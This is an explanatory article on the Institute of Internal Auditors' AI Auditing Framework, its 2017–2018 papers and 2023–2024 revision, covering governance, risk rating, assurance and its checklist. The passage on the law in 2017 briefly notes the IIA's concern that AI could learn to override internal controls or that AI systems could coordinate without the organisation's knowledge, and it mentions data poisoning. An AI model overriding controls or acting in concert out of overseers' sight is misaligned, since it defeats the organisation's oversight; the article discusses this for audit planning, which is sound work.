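# The Institute of Internal Auditors' AI Auditing Framework: the 2023 and 2024 revision

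## Internal audit and the 2017 framework

The Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework is guidance for auditors who examine how their own organisations use AI. It is meant for companies, public agencies and nonprofits. The framework comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that writes internal auditors' standards and awards their main qualification, Certified Internal Auditor. The IIA issued the original framework as three short papers in 2017 and 2018, released a revised version in December 2023, and updated that version in September 2024.

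The IIA was founded in 1941 and is based in Florida. It had more than 265,000 members by August 2026, according to *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), an issue of its newsletter for boards.

### Internal and external auditors

Internal audit is a function inside an organisation that independently examines how the organisation governs itself, manages risk and controls its work. It is led by the chief audit executive and reports to the board, which here includes an audit committee or equivalent body that oversees management. An internal control is a measure, such as an access restriction or a review, that keeps a risk within acceptable limits.

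External auditors come from an outside accounting firm and give a yearly opinion on the financial statements for a period that has ended. Internal auditors review controls throughout the year and across the whole organisation, as the IIA explains in its *About the profession frequently asked questions*, and they look ahead to what may go wrong. External auditors are responsible to shareholders and internal auditors to the board, according to *The relationship between external audit and internal audit* by ICAS, a British accountancy body.

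In its second framework paper, the IIA expected external auditors to care mostly about outcomes, such as whether an algorithm a bank uses to value its loans has a material effect on the accounts. An internal auditor would also want to know who approved the algorithm, where its data came from and who can alter it.

The IIA acknowledges that internal auditors are in an awkward position because they must review the conduct of the management that employs them. To address this, the chief audit executive reports to the chief executive on day-to-day administration, but to the audit committee on audit plans and results. The committee also decides the chief audit executive's appointment, pay and removal.

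### Assurance and advice

Internal auditors provide two kinds of service, assurance and advice. Assurance is an independent, evidence-based assessment of whether controls and processes work. In advisory work, auditors advise managers without taking over their decisions. The standards in force in 2017, which the IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) sets beside their successors, distinguish the two services by the number of parties involved. Assurance generally involves three: the people who run a process, the auditor who assesses it, and the people who rely on the assessment. Advice involves only the auditor and the client. The auditor determines the scope of an assurance engagement but agrees the scope of advisory work with the client.

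Assurance also needs criteria, which specify how things ought to be. The auditor compares the actual situation with the criteria, and the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) call any gap a "finding". The nature, timing and extent of the work determine whether the result is reasonable or limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that controls reduce the risks, while limited assurance is a lower level that usually rests on less evidence.

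### The Three Lines Model and auditor independence

In the IIA's 2020 Three Lines Model, the first line runs operations and manages their risks, the second supports and monitors risk management, and the third is internal audit. If a company screens job applicants with an AI tool, the recruiting department is in the first line, the privacy and compliance staff who monitor the tool are in the second, and the internal auditors examine the work of both. An organisation may combine first- and second-line roles, but the IIA keeps internal audit separate. The IIA treats second-line staff as part of management even when they report directly to the board.

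The 2017 papers predate this model and use its forerunner, the "three lines of defense". In announcing the change, the IIA (2020) reasoned that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. It updated the statement again on 8 July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* page presents the new version as the replacement for the earlier paper. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure survives.

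To stay independent, auditors must not make management decisions or give assurance on activities that they run or recently ran. Under the 2024 IIA standards, an auditor who was responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months is presumed unable to assess it objectively, since people reviewing their own work may overlook its mistakes. An audit function that has advised on a subject may still give assurance on it, but the chief audit executive must first confirm that the advice has not impaired objectivity, and must choose the staff accordingly.

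### Part I: six components within a strategy

Part I of the framework, the IIA's *Artificial Intelligence: Considerations for the Profession of Internal Auditing* (2017), is mostly an introduction. The IIA wrote that every audit function should include AI in its risk assessment and consider it for the audit plan. Where an organisation already uses AI, auditors should give assurance on how managers handle the risks of unreliable algorithms and data. Where it is only exploring AI, auditors should advise on projects from the beginning, but should not own or be responsible for implementing AI processes, policies or procedures.

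The framework proper starts from the organisation's AI strategy. Auditors ask first whether there is one, whether the organisation invests in AI research and development, and whether it has plans to identify threats and opportunities. Within that setting the IIA placed six components:

- AI governance covers the structures and procedures for directing and monitoring AI, including who is accountable and whether those people have the necessary skills.
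- Data architecture and infrastructure covers how people and systems reach data, who owns it, and how the organisation protects it from collection to destruction.
- Data quality concerns the completeness, accuracy and reliability of the data behind the algorithms.
- Measuring performance means defining metrics that tie AI to business objectives, which managers then monitor.
- The human factor covers human error and bias in design, testing against the original objective, transparency, and legal and ethical use of the output.
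- The black box factor concerns systems whose way of reaching their outputs users and auditors cannot see or understand.

The last of these relies on a weak account of the technology. Part I uses a classification of four types of AI from Arend Hintze, a researcher at Michigan State University: reactive machines, machines with limited memory, machines that understand others' thoughts, and self-aware machines. The IIA placed most existing systems in the first two types and linked the black box problem to the last two, which it described as machines that can learn on their own. But systems that learn from data were already in use. Part II opens with Google's AutoML, a machine-learning algorithm that builds other machine-learning algorithms, and a Microsoft tool for building deep neural networks. An auditor who took the classification literally could have treated opacity as a future problem.

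### Parts II and III: three components and seven elements

The later papers, Parts II and III, share the title *The IIA's Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework: Practical Applications*. Part II is labelled "Part A" and dates from 2017, while Part III is labelled "Part B" and has a 2018 copyright. In both, the IIA regrouped the material from the original six components into three components with seven elements.

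| Component | Elements |
|---|---|
| AI Strategy | Cyber Resilience; AI Competencies |
| Governance | Data Architecture & Infrastructure; Data Quality; Measuring Performance |
| The Human Factor | Ethics; The Black Box |

Strategy, which was the setting in Part I, is now a component. The framework also now includes cyber resilience and staff competencies, which Part I discussed outside it. Ethics has become an element, and the black box has changed from a component to an element of the human factor. The IIA did not explain the change or apply it consistently. A case study of Facebook in Part II still refers to ethics and performance measurement as "components".

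Later accounts mix the versions. The IIA's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a brief from August 2023, dates all three papers to 2017 and describes only the six components. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, attributes the three components to Part I, which does not contain them. In *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues organise the Spanish institute's audit programme under strategy and the original six components, adding algorithmic bias to the human-factor heading. The term "the 2017 framework" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the arrangement.

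### The law as the IIA found it

In Part II the IIA reported that no regulation dealt exclusively with AI. It instead pointed auditors to the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was then due to take effect in May 2018. Both protect personal information, which AI systems often take as input. The GDPR also gave people a qualified right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or other significant consequences.

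There were signs that more regulation might follow. The US Food and Drug Administration already recommended that medical device makers audit the methods of outside software developers, including AI developers. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, had warned that firms supplying AI to banks might not be subject to financial supervision. The IIA therefore advised organisations to ask, without waiting for legislation, whether their AI activities fitted the spirit of existing law, and to run "what if?" exercises on malicious use and unintended harm. It also raised the possibility that AI could weaken internal controls by learning to override rules, or that AI systems could work together without the organisation's knowledge.

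All this is now a record of its time. The EU approved its AI Act in May 2024, as Tortosa Illana and colleagues recount.

### From audit objectives to procedures

The main practical content of Parts II and III is a set of tables. Each table pairs something the auditor wants to establish or achieve (an objective) with activities or procedures for doing so. The paraphrased pairs below show the range.

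| Area | Objective | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Records show what the AI decided and why | Review the audit trails and judge whether they contain enough information |
| Governance | Staff follow AI policies, and the policies work | Watch employees at work, interview a random sample, follow up hotline reports, test access controls |
| Data quality | The algorithms and their data are reliable | Sample the raw input data; verify that the organisation checks AI outcomes against real-world outcomes and corrects discrepancies |
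| Ethics | Outcomes are free from unintended bias | Compare intended with actual results; if they differ, determine whether bias is the cause |
| Black box | The organisation understands its algorithms | Interview those responsible for outcomes and verify that they could explain how the AI works |
| Measuring performance | The AI's vulnerabilities are known | Apply banks' stress-testing techniques to see how the AI performs in extreme scenarios |

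An auditor with no background in AI could start work from these tables, which show where to apply ordinary audit skills such as reviewing an audit trail, testing who has access and sampling inputs. The data-quality pair is probably the most useful. It covers the underlying data and an important control, which is whether anyone in the organisation checks the system's output against what later happened. The auditor verifies that managers have a method for this comparison and act on the results, but does not make the comparison.

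Other pairs are much less helpful. The IIA did not say how large a sample of raw data to draw or what defects to look for in it. Its stress-testing entry, in Part III, is a single sentence with no scenarios and no threshold for failure. The black-box procedure depends on finding someone who can explain the algorithm, and it has no fallback for systems that nobody can explain, which are the ones the term "black box" describes. The entry on giving assurance over first-line controls and second-line oversight is hardly a procedure, since it tells auditors to embrace robotics and other forms of AI in their own work.

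The papers' coverage of bias is their weakest. Part II has auditors verify that policies exist to limit bias in input data, but the only check for bias in results is the comparison of intended with actual results in the table above. The IIA used "intended results" to mean the strategic objectives of the AI activity, and a system can meet those objectives and still treat some groups worse than others. In an example from Part II's Facebook case study, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that advertisers could use the company's targeting tools to exclude certain races. If the objective was to let advertisers choose their audience, the tools were achieving it, and the auditor would have found no variance to investigate. The papers don't tell auditors to compare error rates or outcomes between groups. Part III also uses the term "algorithmic bias" loosely. Its main example is a credit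 model that misses a coming rise in defaults when tax benefits expire, which is a forecasting failure and a different problem from that of the criminal-risk software mentioned a few lines later.

The treatment of independence is firmer, though not entirely consistent. In Part III, the IIA allows auditors to run working sessions on how to establish AI performance metrics but forbids them to establish or own the metrics, which clearly applies the general rule. But Part II has internal audit represented on the senior management team, and Part I has it "ensure" that the organisation deals with ethical issues, a task that, read strictly, belongs to management.

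Some of the looseness was deliberate. The IIA described the procedures as examples, not a prescribed audit plan, and told auditors to customise them. That was reasonable, since its members work in every sector and little other guidance was available. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) found that most writing on internal audit and AI dealt with how auditors can use AI, and named the IIA series as one of the few exceptions. But the looseness left auditors with too few criteria. They had to judge for themselves whether an audit trail was "sufficient" or a policy adequate, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

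In an August 2023 brief, the IIA still called the framework "largely relevant". Eric Wilson, an audit director interviewed for the brief, thought it had been ahead of its time. At a former employer, Wilson's team had linked data science, process automation and AI into one system and written a set of controls for each part. They then realised that they also needed controls over the whole system, including limits on how far the AI could modify the other parts. The 2017 and 2018 tables, however, contain no procedure for testing such limits.

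## The revision, and what it asks of boards and managers

### From the 2023 brief to the September 2024 text

Nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the IIA published the brief that still called its 2017 framework "largely relevant". The freelance writer Dennis (2023), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution Part 2*, limited that verdict to "most internal audit areas". The evaluation was not independent, because the IIA was publishing a review of its own work and Eric Wilson, the only practitioner Dennis interviewed for it, sat on two of the IIA's committees.

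The brief did cover problems with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. These include copyright infringement in the output and data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with a model's training data. Wilson also explained to the IIA why errors in training can spread. If someone teaches a conventional system that one shade of red is blue, it gets that shade wrong, but an AI system taught the same thing may treat every shade of red as blue.

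The IIA released a revised framework on 18 December 2023. Its *Announcing the AI Knowledge Center* (2023) presented the framework alongside an introduction to AI for auditors and a guide to using ChatGPT in audit work. The IIA released an updated text on 13 September 2024.

The IIA's announcements do not describe what changed between those two versions. On its page for the September text, the IIA lists what is new: fuller coverage of generative AI, more attention to governance and ethics, updated examples, closer links to risk management and board oversight, and practical guidance for both advice and assurance. But it does not say which earlier version it is comparing the text with. The IIA's *Framework de Auditoria de Inteligência Artificial*, the Portuguese edition of the September text, calls the document an update of the 2017 version and never mentions December 2023. George Barham, the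 IIA's director of standards and professional guidance, also used the 2017 original as the starting point in an IIA podcast.

The limited evidence suggests a light edit. *An Updated Auditing Framework for the Ever-Changing World of AI* (2024), a January notice from IIA Netherlands, already described a framework in four parts, so the structure did not change. The September text lists related professional standards under the numbering of the Global Internal Audit Standards, which the IIA published in January 2024, so that list is probably new or revised. But none of the dated works in the bibliography is later than 2023, and the glossary still takes some definitions from a 2017 edition of the IIA's professional guidance.

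### Four parts and three domains

The document has the following parts:

- Part 1 is an overview of AI's history, types and uses, from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence to ChatGPT.
- Part 2 covers first steps, such as finding out where the organisation uses AI, what data the systems depend on and how the organisation protects that data.
- Part 3 is the framework proper, with three domains: governance, management and internal audit.
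- Part 4 contains a checklist and a glossary.

The domains follow the Three Lines Model, but they do not match the lines one to one. The governance domain belongs to the governing body, which oversees management and is not itself a line. The management domain covers the first and second lines. The internal audit domain covers the third line's assurance and advisory work.

How the three lines model applies to AI depends on who builds the system. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to organisations that provide AI services. There the first line is the department that develops and operates the system, and the second is the risk management department that acts as a check on it. When a company buys its AI, the developers work for the supplier, outside the company's three lines, and the company can influence them only through its contract. Much of the management domain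 is about making up for this lack of direct control.

Organizations can also adopt the three lines model without putting it into practice. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* identifies poor implementation of the three lines as a common obstacle, and *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* says audit committees should examine whether the lines work in practice.

The AI Auditing Framework covers the work of boards and managers at length. The IIA reasons that auditors must understand how an organisation should manage AI before they can advise on it or assess it. The governance and management domains therefore serve as a baseline. An auditor can encourage managers to adopt the practices in these domains, or can compare them with what managers do. The IIA has no authority over boards or managers, so its recommendations bind them only if the organisation adopts them.

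### Governance: strategy, goals and the board

In the governance domain, the board oversees how managers plan, run and monitor AI. The IIA asks it mainly to judge how well the organisation manages its AI operations and whether it is reaching its AI goals in a way that fits its stated values. The board should also watch whether the organisation's use of AI causes harm and whether the people responsible for AI have the skills they need.

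All this starts with an AI strategy, which should be specific to the organisation and draw on several departments. The IIA expects organisations to revisit the strategy repeatedly and asks internal auditors to work with managers on a timetable for reviewing it. It does not suggest an interval, so a review every three years would satisfy the text, though that would be hard to defend for a technology that changes this quickly.

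The strategy needs goals, and the IIA wants them to be "SMART": specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. This is meant to stop organisations from adopting AI tools without a clear reason. The IIA also lists 16 desirable attributes of AI that organisations can build into their goals, including accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability and efficiency.

The attributes are not yet SMART goals, and turning them into goals is the difficult part. Suppose the company that screens job applicants with an AI tool wants the tool to be fair. It must first decide how to measure fairness. A usable goal might be to halve the time from application to shortlist by June while keeping the selection rates of men and women within an agreed margin. The attributes can also conflict. To check for ethnic bias, the company may need data on applicants' ethnicity, but a strict privacy policy would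 prohibit collecting it. The IIA does not rank the attributes or discuss such conflicts, so an auditor can check that managers considered them but has no basis in the framework for saying that the managers chose wrongly.

The strategy should also fit the organisation's risk appetite, the level of risk it is willing to accept. According to the IIA, an organisation that is cautious elsewhere may have no good reason to be bold with AI, while one with a history of taking risks may accept more risk. Either way, it should identify its AI risks while planning the strategy.

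This is sensible as a test of consistency, but it works best for risks the organisation itself bears. If an AI project wastes money, the owners who accepted the risk bear the loss, but if a screening tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants, the harm falls on people who had no say in the company's risk appetite. The IIA tells organisations to respect their ethical, social and legal responsibilities, but beyond what the law requires, it leaves each organisation to decide what those responsibilities are.

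The framework describes the board's own duties rather loosely. The IIA says boards will probably be involved in AI strategy, because AI can drastically change a business. It wants managers to report to the board on progress and on bad results, such as ethical problems or leaks of confidential information, but it does not specify how often they should report or which AI decisions the board should keep for itself. The IIA has since added the *AI Framework Support Tools*, which include a questionnaire for auditors assessing a board's oversight of AI. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described these tools in August 2026 as a recent addition.

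### The first line: running AI under control

Managers are responsible for designing internal controls and keeping them effective. The IIA advises them to start with their existing controls, since many organisations already test controls over user access, cybersecurity, software development, system changes, and backups. A weakness in any of these may also affect AI. For a general structure, the IIA points to COBIT and COSO, two established internal control frameworks.

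The first step is to make an executive responsible for AI initiatives and have an AI leadership team monitor them. The IIA would include AI or data science managers, the chief information security officer, key IT staff, and people from legal, finance, risk management and compliance on this team. Finance would track the projects' costs and returns. Internal audit may join as an adviser if the arrangement protects its independence.

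The suggested cross-functional team does not include the department that uses the tool. In the hiring example, this would leave out the recruiters, who are the most likely to notice that the tool keeps rejecting good candidates. The team also mixes first-line managers with the second-line risk and compliance staff who are supposed to challenge them. This is useful for sharing information, but the second-line staff may find it harder to criticise a project they helped approve.

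The IIA regards an acceptable-use policy for AI as one of the organisation's top priorities. The policy should cover cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risks of particular AI tools. Employees who want to use AI should follow a documented approval procedure, which also helps the organisation maintain an inventory of its AI systems and their purposes, users, owners and risks. The IIA suggests circulating the draft policy to all staff for comment, training them on it and including it in the employee handbook.

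An approval procedure records only the people who ask for approval, so an employee who pastes customer data into a public chatbot without permission will not appear in the inventory. Part 2 partly addresses this by telling auditors to ask about AI use in several departments, since it may be informal and IT may not know about all of it.

Supplier contracts are the next control. Managers should define what each supplier does, monitor its work and obtain its SOC report, an independent auditor's report on the supplier's controls. The IIA also wants the service agreement to include a right to audit, so that the customer can inspect the supplier's controls itself. Managers should find out how outside developers test their algorithms, and auditors should consider the suppliers' own suppliers.

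A SOC report may show that a supplier restricts access to its servers without showing whether its model treats applicants fairly. A contractual right to audit could provide that information if it covers models and training data and the customer has people who can examine them. A small customer of a large AI company may be unable to negotiate such a right, and the IIA offers no alternative for that case.

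Within each project, managers should control the data. They can check that record totals match when data moves between systems, review error reports, and set up controls that detect anomalies. Only people working on the project should have access. The IIA also calls for segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person controls all of it. In its example, changing the algorithms that process the data is the developers' job, so database administrators, who look after the input data, should not be able to do it.

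The example fits conventional software, where the code determines how the system treats the data, better than it fits machine learning. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, so someone who can alter the training data can alter the model without touching any code. The IIA recognises in Part 2 that people who can edit data can affect an AI system's results. So besides separating the two roles, an organisation needs to put changes to training data through the same review and approval as changes to code.

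Testing is the last main control. Every project should have defined objectives, deadlines, resources, legal requirements, a risk assessment and measures of success. Before launch, future users and AI specialists should test whether the system works as designed. Testing should continue after launch because results can change as the input data changes. Managers then report problems upwards, including control weaknesses elsewhere in the organisation that could affect the project.

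Continued testing is probably the most valuable requirement in the management domain. A screening tool that worked well on last year's applicants may do badly when the company starts hiring for different jobs, and a single test before launch would not show this. But the IIA sets no pass mark and does not specify who can stop a launch or withdraw a system that fails. An organisation could test regularly, record poor results and keep using the system, and the auditor would have to use the organisation's own targets to argue that this was unacceptable.

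### The second line: rating risks and responding to them

The second line supports and checks this work. The IIA wants risk managers to join the first discussions of every AI project, together with compliance, legal and internal audit. An organisation with an established risk process should consider a separate assessment for AI. If that is not practical, it should at least include AI in its general assessment. AI usually counts as a technology risk, but the IIA notes that it can equally be a legal, financial, social or environmental one.

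Risk managers first ask which events would threaten the organisation's AI goals. The IIA lists possible consequences: discriminatory results, loss of privacy, lack of accountability, transparency or explanation, financial harm, environmental damage, misinformation and copyright infringement. It took the list from a 2023 Forbes article, which is a weak basis for professional guidance. The list omits data poisoning, although the IIA's own brief had warned of it in August 2023. An organisation that treated the list as complete would miss important risks.

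The next step is to rate each risk by its impact and likelihood. Together these give the inherent risk, which is the risk before accounting for controls. Risk managers then judge how well the controls work to determine the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If this is still above the acceptable level, the organisation has to decide what to do.

The IIA doesn't prescribe a scale, but many organisations score impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. If the company with the screening tool scores discrimination 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, the inherent risk is 20. If bias tests and human review reduce the likelihood to 2, the residual risk is 10. The company then compares that with the level of risk it has agreed to accept.

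The inputs to this calculation are mostly judgements. The IIA warns that the impact of AI risks is hard to quantify because it can be legal, social, financial and reputational at once. It gives no similar warning about likelihood, which may be even harder to estimate for a new system with no history of failures. The reduction from 4 to 2 also assumes that the controls work, which only testing can establish.

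The IIA is inconsistent about which risks come first. In Part 3 it tells organisations to deal with the highest-impact risks first, but its checklist in Part 4 ranks risks by impact and likelihood combined. The difference matters a lot for rare but very serious failures, because the two rules can rank them in opposite ways. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 comes ahead of one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 under the first rule, but behind it under the second, where multiplying the scores gives 5 and 12.

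There are four possible responses to a risk. The examples here apply them to the screening tool.

| Response | What the organisation does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Applies controls to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or takes steps to benefit from favourable outcomes | A recruiter reviews every rejection |
| Tolerate | Accepts the risk because the benefits justify it | The company accepts that the tool will misread some unusual CVs |
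| Transfer | Passes some or all of the risk to others, for instance through insurance or outsourcing | The company insures itself against discrimination claims |
| Terminate | Drops the planned action or the goal behind it | The company stops using AI to screen applicants |

The Portuguese edition labels the first response "Ameaça" ("threat"). The definition next to it is about applying controls, so the translator evidently misread "treat".

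Transferring risk has limits that the IIA does not discuss. Insurance compensates the company for a discrimination claim, but it does nothing for the applicants the tool rejected. Outsourcing can add to the risk, because an outside supplier may disclose less about a system than the company's own developers would. The IIA tells organisations to keep reviewing their responses, since the risks may change during a project.

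### The black box and the silent supplier

The IIA treats most AI risks as familiar ones that existing methods can handle. It makes an exception for black-box systems and singles out deep learning, in which models process data through many layers of calculation. If nobody can document how a system reaches its results, risk managers lack the evidence that the rest of the process requires.

The IIA proposes three steps for risk managers and auditors, and illustrates them with a supplier that will not give details of its training data:

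1. They identify where information is missing and report it. In the example, they document the supplier's silence about the training data and disclose it as a potential risk.
2. They keep assessing what the gap could lead to and keep the board informed. In the example, the system produces several biased results that suggest a problem with the training data, and the auditors tell the board.
3. They advise on how to reduce the risk. In the example, the organisation moves to another supplier with better documentation of its data.

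Disclosing the gap does not by itself reduce the risk. Under the IIA's definitions, a risk falls when its impact or likelihood falls, and a note in a risk register changes neither. If the screening tool's residual risk was 10 before the disclosure, it is still 10 afterwards. In the example, the risk falls only at the third step, when the organisation changes supplier. By then the system has already produced biased results and harmed the people affected.

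The disclosure does not detect the bias either. Someone has to check the outputs to notice the bias, and the three steps rely on this separate control without providing for it. An organisation that documented the gap carefully but tested nothing could stay at the first step indefinitely.

Disclosure still has some value. A board that learns about the gap can order tests, limit what the tool can decide, or refuse to renew the contract. If it does none of these, it at least tolerates the risk knowingly. Admitting the gap in the record may also correct the rating, since risk managers who know nothing about the training data have little reason to give bias a low likelihood. Disclosure would help more before the purchase, when the organisation can still make documentation a condition of signing, but in the IIA's example the organisation is already using the supplier.

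The example is also an easy case. The supplier presumably knows what data it used and has chosen not to disclose it, so a more open competitor can provide the equivalent information. A deep-learning supplier may publish everything about its data and still be unable to explain why the model rejected a particular applicant. Switching to another deep-learning supplier would not solve that. The organisation would have to use a simpler model that people can follow, have a person make the decision, or test the outputs heavily and accept that it cannot explain individual results. The general risk responses allow for all of these, but the IIA does not work through any of them for a system that nobody can explain.

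## What it asks of internal auditors, and what changed from 2017

### Finding out what AI there is

The IIA has auditors start by finding out what AI the organisation has, usually well before they encounter black-box problems. They look for references to AI in its policies, strategic plan, recent board reports and notes from risk-assessment meetings. For background, the IIA refers them to its own guides, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and British guidelines on developing secure AI systems.

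Auditors then talk to staff and executives. If the organisation has built its own AI, they ask the data science team what each system does, what data it uses, and what its limits, risks and ethical implications are. If nobody is sure whether the organisation uses AI at all, they start with the IT department. The IIA also suggests asking the finance chief and other executives, whom auditors often know from earlier work, whether there is an AI strategy, who is responsible for managing AI risk, and how executives involve the board.

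The IIA's reason for starting with IT is weak. It cites a 2022 PwC survey in which 74% of technology leaders used AI to support decisions, compared with 60% to 62% of leaders in operations, customer experience and strategy. The gap is modest, and the survey predates the spread of generative AI into ordinary office work, where anyone with a browser can now use a chatbot without IT's help.

These conversations produce the AI inventory that the approval procedure helps to maintain. For each use, the inventory should also list the department, the specific tool, who manages it and who oversees it. Auditors either review the managers' inventory or help them create one, perhaps during the yearly risk assessment, and the IIA wants it updated frequently. Later work depends heavily on this list, since auditors are unlikely to examine a system they don't know about.

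The IIA is careless about who owns the inventory. In the main text, auditors work on it with managers, but the Part 4 checklist includes "create an inventory" as one of the auditor's own steps. An audit team that creates and maintains the list is running a control that it will later have to assess.

### Data, access, security and suppliers

Next, auditors find out which of the organisation's data each system uses and how managers look after that data. The IIA treats AI here like any other software that depends on data, so auditors consider qualities such as accuracy, completeness, privacy and integrity. They also find out who can edit the data and which administrators have access to it.

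Most internal auditors already test their organisation's general IT controls. For cybersecurity, the IIA asks them to check whether the same controls protect the data behind AI. Its examples are encryption, antivirus software, intrusion detection, security event logs, staff training against phishing, and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system.

Auditors also need to know whether the organisation, a supplier, or both hold the data. If a supplier holds it, auditors look at the supplier's SOC report and ask whether managers know about any weaknesses it describes and have protected the data against them.

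This is a realistic programme for an ordinary audit team, because most of it needs no new skills. But it mainly covers what surrounds the model. A system could have clean data, tight access controls and a good supplier report and still give customers wrong answers.

### Advice or assurance

In 2017 the IIA based the choice between advice and assurance on whether the organisation already used AI, but the revised framework bases it on the organisation's maturity in using AI. The IIA reasons that an organisation new to AI may need auditors to advise it as it explores, while a more mature one will probably want assurance that its established processes and controls work.

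The maturity rule makes some sense, since auditors can't test controls that don't exist yet. But an immature organisation may already have AI dealing with its customers, and the rule then favours advice where the board most needs an independent assessment. The 2017 rule handled this case better. The IIA words the new rule as a tendency, though, and allows auditors to give both advice and assurance, so a sensible team would decide system by system and give assurance on anything already in use.

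### Limited or reasonable assurance

At the start of Part 3, the IIA expects auditors to be able to give only limited assurance on AI, because the technology is complex and changes quickly. In the internal audit domain, it describes the reasonable assurance that controls can provide and says auditors should apply the same logic to AI.

The IAASB, which sets international assurance standards for accountants, defines the two levels more exactly, though its definitions do not bind internal auditors. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the access controls worked". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a weaker conclusion, such as "we found nothing to suggest that the access controls did not work".

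The level of assurance depends on the work done. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) shows that the IIA added this principle to its definitions only that year. If auditors read 60 randomly chosen chatbot conversations and find no wrong answers, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If they read 300 and find none, they can be equally confident that it is below about 1%, even though the chatbot is just as complex.

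On this view, complexity alone is a poor reason to expect only limited assurance, and rapid change is a better one. If the supplier replaces the model a week later, the 300 conversations are evidence about a system the organisation no longer uses.

The two statements can be reconciled if auditors choose the level of assurance separately for each question. They could give reasonable assurance on who had access, whether managers approved the system and whether anyone tested it, but only limited assurance on whether its answers are fair and accurate. The IIA does not draw this distinction. Alternatively, "reasonable" may describe what controls achieve and "limited" what auditors can conclude, but the IIA blurs this by applying the logic of reasonable assurance to the auditors too. The IIA's web page for the framework mentions only reasonable assurance, so a board member who read only that page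 would expect more than the framework offers.

An auditor also cannot use limited assurance to make up for missing evidence. Under the IAASB standard, limited assurance must raise the reader's confidence by more than a trivial amount. A practitioner who cannot reach that level must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw, unless a qualified conclusion would be enough. An auditor whose AI supplier reveals almost nothing may be in that position, and the IIA's framework does not provide for it.

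### Auditing without AI expertise

The IIA acknowledges that many auditors feel unprepared to audit AI. It lists four difficulties: AI's complexity, how fast its abilities and risks grow, the lack of established audit methods, and the shortage of training. The IIA says auditors need a disciplined approach and a working knowledge of AI, but not expertise in every subject they audit. They can hire outside specialists for tasks such as deciphering algorithms.

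The IIA's more specific guidance focuses on an AI system's inputs and outputs. Auditors may never understand everything that happens in between, but they can assess what the organisation does to make the inputs accurate and find out how it examines the outputs. The IIA compares this with ordinary audits of business software. It links inputs and outputs through traceability, by which it means that data and results should fit the business objectives and the requirements of the particular use. Elsewhere it uses "traceability" in the more common sense of keeping audit logs that show what a system did.

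This advice is useful because it gives non-specialists a place to start and stops auditors from giving up on a system because they can't read its code. But the comparison with ordinary software leaves out an important difference. If a payroll program receives the right hours and pay rates, an auditor can calculate what each employee should get and compare. A language model can receive an accurate question and an accurate policy document and still produce a false answer. Checking outputs therefore matters much more for a language model, but the IIA has auditors find out how the organisation reviews outputs without telling them to test any themselves.

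The IIA's glossary defines black-box testing as testing what a product does without knowledge of its code. This method would suit an auditor facing an unexplainable model, but the IIA never applies it in the main text.

### The checklist

Part 4 turns the framework into a checklist of 72 items, two of which have 11 sub-points between them. Each item has a blank cell beside it for its status or results. The first 58 items describe what the organisation should have in place, from an AI strategy to regular updates for the board. The last 14 are the auditor's own steps, in roughly the order described above.

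Half of the first 58 items start with an instruction to ensure something, such as the security chief's involvement in every AI project. That is a manager's job, so an auditor has to rephrase the item as a question and decide what evidence would answer it. The IIA provides no column for evidence and no scale for the status. It also gives every item the same weight, so adding AI to the employee handbook counts as much as testing a system before and after launch.

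Some checklist items set a standard that nobody could meet. For example, one has auditors check how the organisation tests its AI to make sure it is free from bias. A realistic version would name the groups to compare and the largest acceptable difference between them. The IIA presents the checklist as a quick-start guide for auditors to customise, and it works well as a list of topics for a first meeting. But an auditor who filled in all 72 rows from interviews would have a record of what managers said and little evidence that it was true.

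### The two versions compared

| | 2017–2018 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three papers; six components, later regrouped into three components with seven elements | One document in four parts, with three domains |
| Generative AI | Not covered | Described with examples such as ChatGPT, but with no tests of its own |
| Management duties | Brief | Extensive: leadership, policies, suppliers, testing, risk responses |
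| Audit procedures | Tables pairing objectives with procedures | A 72-item checklist |
| Law | Discusses HIPAA and the GDPR | Tells organisations to identify their legal requirements, but discusses neither law |
| Professional standards cited | Mostly on auditors' skills and on planning, performing and reporting audits | Nine, all on how the board authorises and oversees internal audit |

The revision corrects one clear mistake in the 2017 framework. It keeps the four types of AI, now citing IBM, but puts deep learning and generative AI in the second type and calls the third and fourth theoretical. Opacity is therefore a problem with systems that organisations already use.

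An audit needs both criteria and procedures, and the larger change is that the revised text adds the first but cuts back the second. The 2017 papers had too few criteria. The revision supplies many more by describing what good managers do, but it drops the tables listing which records to inspect and what to sample. The IIA could have provided both by adding a procedure to each checklist item, and the Spanish institute's programme from Tortosa Illana and colleagues shows that auditors still want that kind of detail.

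The choice of professional standards makes this worse. Parts I and II listed 13 standards, including those on proficiency, engagement objectives and work programmes, and Part III added those on communicating results. The 2024 text lists nine, numbered 6.1 to 8.4, which are all the standards in the IIA's domain on governing the audit function. They cover subjects such as the audit charter and the chief audit executive's qualifications. The list omits every standard on planning and carrying out an audit. It also omits the standard on competency, although lack of expertise is one of the framework's main concerns. The omitted standards still apply, but a reader who followed the list would not find them.

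### An invented example: the retailer's chatbot

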